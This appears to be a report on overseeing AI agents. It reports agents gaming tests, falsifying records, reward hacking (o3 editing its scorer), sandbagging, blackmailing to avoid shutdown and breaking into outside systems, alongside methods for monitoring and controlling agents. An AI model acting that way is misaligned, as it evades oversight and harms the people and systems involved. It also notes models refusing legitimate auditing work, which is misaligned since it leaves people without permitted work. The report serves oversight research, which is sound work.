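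Companies can monitor totals as well as single actions. A daily cap of $2,000 would stop the agent after 50 refunds, but it would also delay legitimate refunds after a product recall. Hugging Face used a language model to sort its security data, and SecurityBrief UK reports that links between signals exposed the July intrusion. Analysis agents then reconstructed events from a log of more than 17,000 entries. All of this happened after the attackers had got in, so it limited the harm rather than preventing it.

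Separating agents from each other would help at an earlier stage. After the 5 July alert, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs but kept the shared service, and agents found another way to leave messages on it. OpenAI removed the service from the agents' environment only after discovering the attack.

### Errors that an agent and its checker share

If an agent wrongly concludes that "clean up" covers a colleague's files, a checker built on a similar model may make the same mistake. A second checker may then add much less protection than its own miss rate suggests.

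If two checkers each miss 10% of harmful actions and their errors are independent, only 1% (10% × 10%) of those actions get past both. But the first checker may miss an action because it is misleading or unusually hard to judge, which would make the second more likely to miss it too.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the general formula. If the miss rates are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, the share that both miss is:

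p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With two miss rates of 10%, this comes to 1% + ρ × 9%. For 1,000 harmful actions, of which the first checker misses 100, the results are:

| Correlation between errors | Second checker catches, out of 100 | Both miss, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 90 | 10 |
| 0.25 | about 68 | about 33 |
| 0.39 | about 55 | about 45 |
| 1 (identical errors) | 0 | 100 |

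The two middle values come from measurements. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge whether statements were true, and found an average correlation of 0.25 between pairs of models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, and found 0.39.

Kohli's nine judges provided only about as much information as two independent judges, by the same calculation as for runs that share a task (9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2). Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% predicted for independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. This is a problem for juries of models such as Bousetouane's, where agreement is taken as a reason for confidence.

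Other studies also find that models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so better models may not solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a higher rate of 87% on legal questions. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on those questions, below the best single model's 90.5%.

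Measuring how often pairs of models fail together may understate the risk for larger groups. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 models and found that on open-ended maths and coding problems, all of them failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the correlations between pairs would suggest. There was almost no multiple-choice question that every model got wrong. An agent's work is usually open-ended, so the first result is probably more relevant. But none of these studies measured safety checks on agents, and the correlation between two particular checkers could be higher or lower.

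Models can also be biased when they check their own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models and found that they tended to rate an action as safer when it appeared earlier in the conversation as their own than when the same action appeared in a new conversation. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve a code change that followed an attacker's planted instruction. Simply telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. Developers can avoid much of this bias by giving the action to a checker in a new conversation, as Claude Code and Codex already do, but the checker can still miss errors that it shares with the first model.

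Using a checker from another company appears to help only slightly. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' comparisons, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Any benefit can also disappear if the second checker is less accurate. If the first checker misses 10% of failures, a similar one that also misses 10% leaves 4.2% uncaught at a correlation of 0.36, while a more different one that misses 15% leaves 4.3% uncaught at 0.26.

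A company should therefore choose a second checker by planting known failures and counting how many get past both. It can also find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave two models pairs of opposite statements, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. But the method doesn't detect the error if both models reject the true statement and accept the false one. Such cases made up between 22% and 95% of the shared errors, depending on the set-up.

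Protection that doesn't rely on a model's judgement, such as a permission limit, is less likely to fail for the same reason as the agent. Human judgement also differs from a model's, but their errors aren't completely independent. In Anthropic's experiment, testers also seemed to have more trouble spotting the dangerous commands that the automated check missed.

### Tests that the agent treats differently

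If an agent misbehaves in 5% of real runs but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises four out of five tests, its failure rate in tests will be 1%. Running more tests of the same kind would make that figure more precise, but it would still understate the real rate.

The rule of three fails for the same reason. If the agent mistook only 60 of 300 clean test runs for real work, the upper limit on its failure rate in real work is about 5% instead of 1%. The tester usually can't tell which 60 those were.

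The July incident provides related evidence, because agents changed their behaviour to suit a check that OpenAI had not set up. They had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected a model to read their transcripts and confirm that they had used the specified flaw. They put great effort into satisfying this check, and at least 20% of those METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. However, the agents knew they were being tested and still behaved badly, so the incident isn't an example of an agent that behaves well only in tests.

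OpenAI's later experiments show how unrepresentative a test can be even if models recognising the test plays no part. When OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers' agents use, the rate at which models broke into outside infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold. The original tests would have greatly overstated the danger in the customer set-up, and testing only the customer set-up would have greatly understated the danger in research runs.

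Tests may also make a model look better at monitoring itself than it is in use. Khullar and colleagues found that the bias models show towards their own actions was much weaker, or absent, when they judged actions taken by another model or a person. Developers often test checkers on a fixed set of such actions.

Companies can make tests more representative by building them from real tasks and using the same instructions, tools and permissions as in live work. They can then compare the results with a random sample of live runs. If an agent cheats in 1% of tests and 3% of similar live runs, the tests understate how often it cheats. This comparison works poorly for the most serious failures, because live runs seldom give the agent a chance to cause them, and creating that chance on purpose could put a real customer database at risk. To prevent those failures, companies need limits that hold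 whether or not the agent thinks it is in a test.

### Transcripts that people can't judge or trust

A reviewer may read the right run and still miss the failure because the work is too long or too specialised. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. A transcript of one million tokens is roughly 750,000 words and takes 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute, so reading 1,300 of that length would take one person more than 30 years.

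The investigators therefore relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself hard to check. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent suggested the first might have exaggerated the problem. METR saw no specific sign that its analysis agents were lying, but it isn't confident that it would have noticed. It believes a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of their errors, though no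 team could have read everything in the six days available.

Transcripts may also be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' stated reasoning did not match what drove their actions and their reports concealed failures. In the July incident, METR found false records of some tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases it found were all small, obvious experiments, but it can't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI, by contrast, states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, unless OpenAI means different logs or a narrower kind of tampering.

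The agents' written reasoning was nevertheless some of the best evidence of what had happened. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (HF is Hugging Face). Most attempts to mislead seem to have targeted the automated scorer rather than human readers. A company can learn a lot when an agent admits to a problem in its reasoning, but the lack of an admission doesn't prove that nothing went wrong.

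Records that the agent can't alter are a useful safeguard. A bank statement shows whether a refund went out, whatever is in the transcript, and a network log kept on another computer shows which addresses an agent contacted. METR made a similar comparison by taking 100 random messages from the board and searching its transcripts for the actions that produced them. It concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, although parts of many transcripts were missing.

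Independent records don't help a reviewer who can't judge the work. Smaller changes are easier to understand, and a specialist can repeat an important calculation without seeing the agent's answer. If nobody can tell whether a result is right, the company can still use it in a way that can be undone, for example by trying new code on a copy of the database before letting it change the original.

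## Can this kind of oversight extend to more capable agents?

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). That is up to 880,000 agent-hours of work. Reading 1% of it at the speed the agents produced it would take one person 8,800 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. To read that 1% within the same 88 hours, OpenAI would have needed 100 people reading day and night.

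These figures are rough. Agents produce nothing to read while they wait for programs to finish, but they write much faster than people read.

Sampling helps, because 300 clean runs are enough to infer a failure rate below about 1%, however many agents there are. But longer runs take longer to read. A reviewer who reads as fast as the agents work would need 26,400 hours, or about 13 years of full-time work, to read 300 runs of 88 hours each.

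Ordinary coding work has the same problem on a smaller scale. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that each instruction typically set off about 10 actions and an average of 2,400 words of output. An instruction typically produced 3,200 words in expert users' sessions and about 600 in novices' sessions. Experts, who are best able to review an agent's work, therefore have more to review per instruction.

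### Work beyond the reviewer's skill

Reading more runs helps only if the reader can recognise a failure. A reader who notices one in 20 failures has to read about 20 times as many runs to find one as a reader who notices every failure.

Wang and colleagues define the verifiability of an agent's work as how often a person judges it correctly. Verifiability therefore depends on the reader as well as the work, and also on how the work is presented. On a standard set of coding problems, agents' solutions are consistently longer than the reference solutions, so even a correct answer can be needlessly hard to check.

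Anthropic's usage data give some idea of how much expertise a person needs. Novices reached a verified success, such as passing tests or committed code, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users with intermediate or greater expertise. Most of the benefit of expertise came from moving beyond the novice level. In sessions that ran into trouble, novices reached a verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%.

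A working knowledge of the subject therefore seems to be enough to direct an agent fairly well. However, a model judged both the users' expertise and the outcomes from transcripts, and a user can get the result they wanted without noticing a hidden fault. Users also made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. An agent given a good goal, such as freeing up disk space, may still choose the wrong files to delete.

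### Can AI assistance make up the difference?

METR's investigators relied on AI agents to read the transcripts of the July 2026 incident. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested how well models do this kind of work. They used transcripts that METR's human reviewers had labelled for two kinds of misconduct, reward hacking and sandbagging (when an agent hides what it can do).

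At a 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest models caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. In one run that every model caught, OpenAI's o3 had edited the function that scored its work so that any answer would pass.

As with auto mode's blocks, most of the flags would be wrong if misconduct were rare. If 100 of 10,000 runs contained reward hacking, and a model caught 98 of them but also flagged 495 other runs, people would have 593 runs to read and only about one flag in six would be right. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches.

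Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is, but not yet suitable where catching nearly every case is important. Having people review a sample of runs can correct the estimate, but it doesn't show which of the unread runs contain the missed cases.

The test also provides little evidence about misconduct that is too subtle for people to detect. If METR's reviewers and a model both missed a case of reward hacking, the test would count it as an honest run. The sandbagging cases avoid this problem because researchers typically produced them by telling a model to sabotage a task and then removing those instructions from the record. But a model following such instructions may leave clearer traces than one that hides its abilities without being told to.

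Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to do any auditing. Hall and Thompson suspect that different wording would have prevented the refusals, but a company that relies on AI reviewers needs to know what happens when one refuses.

A model can also criticise a single piece of work, and a person can then decide whether each criticism is right. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). People working with the critic found about as many bugs as the critic did alone, but reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. The person therefore helped mainly by rejecting bad criticisms, which still requires enough skill to recognise them.

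In a debate, two models argue for different answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. This should work if it is easier to expose a false claim than to defend it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues asked human judges questions about stories the judges hadn't read. They answered correctly 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one.

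Those judges lacked information rather than ability. They could see quotations from the story, and a quotation can settle a dispute about the plot. A claim about the design of a drug or the long-term safety of a large program may not have such a short piece of evidence to settle it.

Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how supervision weakens as the gap in ability between the supervisor and the model it oversees grows. They had models play four games in which one model supervised and another tried to get past it. They estimated how well oversight would work against a model whose general ability was rated 400 Elo points above the first supervisor's. Elo ratings are also used in chess, and a 400-point advantage means winning about 10 times out of 11.

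| Game | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of deception | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The success rates fall further as the capability gap widens. Supervision can also be arranged in a chain, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. A longer chain makes each gap smaller but adds places where supervision can fail. For example, if each check succeeds 95% of the time, all the checks in a chain of ten succeed only about 60% of the time.

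The models are now old and the games are simple, so these percentages aren't reliable estimates for a real agent. The large difference between debate and the other games is more informative, because it suggests that the type of task matters a great deal and that a good result in debate doesn't show that the same models could find a backdoor.

### Results that are easier to check than to produce

A computer has checked OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, so people can know it is correct without following the 880,000 agent-hours of work behind it. To do this, someone writes the proof in a formal language, and a program confirms that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The program gives the same answer every time, however capable the proof's author was. People can read the program once and rely on it for every later proof, much as they do in script review.

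A person still has to read the theorem, because a computer can check a proof but can't determine whether it proves the statement the reader needed. For example, OpenAI's proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. On 20 November 2026, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof for a fluid with no outside force, as Terence Tao reported that month.

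Engineers can prove things about software in the same way. They write a specification, such as "total refunds never exceed $2,000 a day", and a checker confirms that the program always meets it. The program might still refund the wrong customers, because this specification limits only the total. Checking the result also doesn't cover what else the agent did, so an agent could break into another company's computers along the way and still produce a valid proof.

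Some safety research also produces results that are easy to measure. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten known faults in models, such as deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes and used benchmark scores to improve the method. 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks. The best automated methods beat the researchers' methods, and giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help.

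An agent that keeps improving a benchmark score may only be learning to satisfy the benchmark. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) therefore also tested the best methods on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large, and the improvements carried over. The paper argues that safety research needs this kind of automation to keep pace with AI development.

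Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose these faults partly because a benchmark can show whether a fix works, without relying on fallible human judgment. They cite an argument that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks without such a measure, because people may not notice the AI's errors. Finding better ways to supervise more capable agents is one of those tasks.

Much other work has no quick test either. If an agent recommends a way to reorganise a hospital, it may take years to find out whether the advice was good. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. If they are right, automatic checks will cover the work that agents already do best, and open-ended work will still depend on human judgement.

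### More autonomy in stages

A company can give a new agent little access and supervise it closely, then expand its access and reduce supervision as the agent builds up a good record. Utah's prescribing pilots do this with fixed thresholds. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a broader version for new models. OpenAI contains a model in sandboxes during research, then lets its own staff use it under close monitoring, and finally releases it to customers with further protection against misuse.

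The middle stage has already revealed problems that tests missed. OpenAI let a limited number of staff use a model trained for long-running tasks, paused access after seeing new kinds of failure, and used those failures to build new tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that persistence helps such a model solve hard problems but also gives it more chances to take unwanted actions. Restricting access to staff protected customers but still exposed OpenAI's own systems to the failures, so this stage also needs firm limits on what the agent can reach.

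The effect of persistence is easy to underestimate. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of failing in every hour of work. If h is that chance, a run of 88 hours contains at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − h)^88. A company that has tested the agent only on one-hour tasks can use the rule of three to put an upper limit on h:

| Clean one-hour runs | Hourly failure rate is probably below | An 88-hour run could still fail |
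|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 59% of the time |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 8% of the time |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.9% of the time |

An agent that completes 300 short runs without failing could still fail in most of its long ones. Its failure rate on long runs could be higher or lower than an extrapolation from short runs suggests, because agents may fail more often late in a run or may make most of their mistakes at the start. Before a company lets an agent work for days, it should test runs that last for days.

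A new permission also gives the agent new ways to fail. An agent that has never been able to send payments can't have misused them, so its clean record is very little evidence that it would handle them safely. Each important permission therefore needs its own record, just as Utah now requires separate evidence for each group of medications.

Agents that can change their own set-up are harder to oversee in this way, because they might move themselves to a later stage. Luo and Leon-Garcia would let agents alter which agents and tools an application uses while it is running, but only within its behavioral envelope.

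Staging also assumes that an agent's behaviour in the early stages predicts its behaviour later. This may not hold if the agent recognises that it is being closely supervised and behaves better because of it.

### Training agents to behave well unobserved

An agent that behaved well even when it could get away with misconduct would need much less supervision. Carlsmith (2025) makes this the goal in *Giving AIs safe motivations*. Developers can't safely test for it by giving an agent a real chance to do catastrophic harm, so Carlsmith proposes that they train the agent to follow instructions in safe situations and make sure it isn't faking good conduct there. They would then study how its behaviour carries over to new situations until they could justifiably trust it in dangerous ones.

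*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested how far training carries over beyond the situations it covers. Anthropic had found in 2025 that models sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training a model on similar dilemmas improved its score on the original ones but not on separate audits of its behaviour.

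The researchers had more success with training data that looked quite different from the test. In this data, the user faces the dilemma of whether to break a rule or evade oversight to reach a reasonable goal, and the model gives advice. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that 3 million tokens of such advice worked as well on the test as 85 million tokens of test-like data.

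Training on answers that included ethical reasoning cut the blackmail rate from 22% to 3%, whereas training on the same answers without the reasoning cut it only to 15%. Stories about AIs behaving well and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped.

According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test, while Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. The training data differed from the test, so simple memorisation is unlikely to explain the improvement. But a model may recognise that the test's office scenario is fictional, and even one that never resorts to blackmail there may still misbehave in other ways in a real office, such as by misusing a password.

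Lindsey (2026), who works on the same question at Anthropic, is more cautious, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey adds that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues show that good training can carry over to a very different situation, while Lindsey reports that it often doesn't. A developer therefore can't assume that training has carried over to a new setting without testing it there.

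OpenAI nevertheless relies on training more than on monitoring. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, it calls alignment the "primary lever" for preventing misconduct and values monitoring mainly for showing what models do. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Fewer flags probably mean better behaviour, but they could also mean that misconduct has become harder to detect. Astra writes out less of its reasoning than earlier models, so a monitor that reads this reasoning has less evidence. Comparing only the models' actions would help show which explanation is right.

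### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

An AI laboratory's own agents need especially close supervision because they may work on unreleased models and the systems that train those models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors its agents. The first layer is a set of activation probes, small classifiers that check for warning signs in the numbers a model computes as it works. A model then reviews the activity, followed by an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. People respond to the findings, ideally before an incident gets worse.

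The monitoring now covers every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It did not cover research runs like these during the July 2026 incident. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) had found gaps in the system's coverage as it stood that month.

If each layer examines only what the previous one flagged, the misses add up. For example, if each of four layers flags 95% of the real problems it sees, only 81% of them reach a person. OpenAI also audits its current internal traffic and tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

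OpenAI also tries to avoid giving agents a reason to hide misconduct. If developers train a model until the monitor stops flagging it, the model may have learned to behave well or to do the same things less visibly. The monitor can't distinguish between these outcomes, and the developers lose the warning they had before.

The written reasoning that has made many agents fairly easy to monitor is also becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher quoted in Transformer, calls the ability to monitor reasoning a core part of the company's safety strategy, with "no good substitute now". Astra also mentions much more often than Sol did that it is being tested, although it writes less overall.

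Researchers are therefore trying to read models' internal states directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two models together. The first turns the numbers inside a model into a written description, and the second reconstructs those numbers from the description alone. The closer the reconstruction is to the original numbers, the more information the description must contain. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention this in its output.

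The training rewards descriptions that allow the numbers to be recovered, but a person reading them may still misunderstand them, so the researchers confirmed their main findings with other methods. Agents with access to the descriptions did better at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave. The method could help people oversee reasoning that a model never writes down, but it also produces more text for someone to read.

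### Automate, restrict or prepare for failure?

People who accept most of this evidence still disagree about what to do. Much of the disagreement is about whether machines can reliably supervise other machines, and whether society could recover from the failures that the supervising machines miss.

Hall and Thompson think it "seems inescapable" that models will have to oversee other models. OpenAI already comes close to this. Automated layers examine its agents' activity, and people handle what the layers find. On this view, people should write the rules and decide the exceptional cases, since only machines can read everything.

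The strongest objection is that people would see only the exceptions that a machine had flagged, so an error shared by the agent and its monitors would never reach them. Reviewers who handle only rare, difficult cases would also lose the everyday practice that Mitchell and colleagues consider necessary for good judgement. Planted failures and random samples of unflagged runs would help with both problems, but only for failures that people can recognise.

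Others would slow the growth of agents' capabilities. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and exceed each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Wang and colleagues propose a milder change, in which developers aim for agents that people can understand, steer and check, instead of agents that can do as much as possible alone. They regard this as more than a temporary measure until models improve.

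A limit on ability works only if laboratories can measure ability and all of them comply. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A laboratory that complied could also fall behind one that didn't. If companies let agents do only what people can follow step by step, they would lose results such as the Navier–Stokes proof, which people can trust without following the search for it.

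Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan put more weight on the society and institutions around the agents. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change. They therefore call for institutional reform, and describe society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks. For example, a bank that can reverse fraudulent payments is better protected against a bad agent, even if no one reads the agent's transcript.

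One advantage of this approach is that nobody has to predict which failure will happen. But it only works for harm that people can survive and repair, and institutions may not adapt in time. In the same month that agents broke into Hugging Face, the European Union postponed some duties under its AI Act by 16 months.
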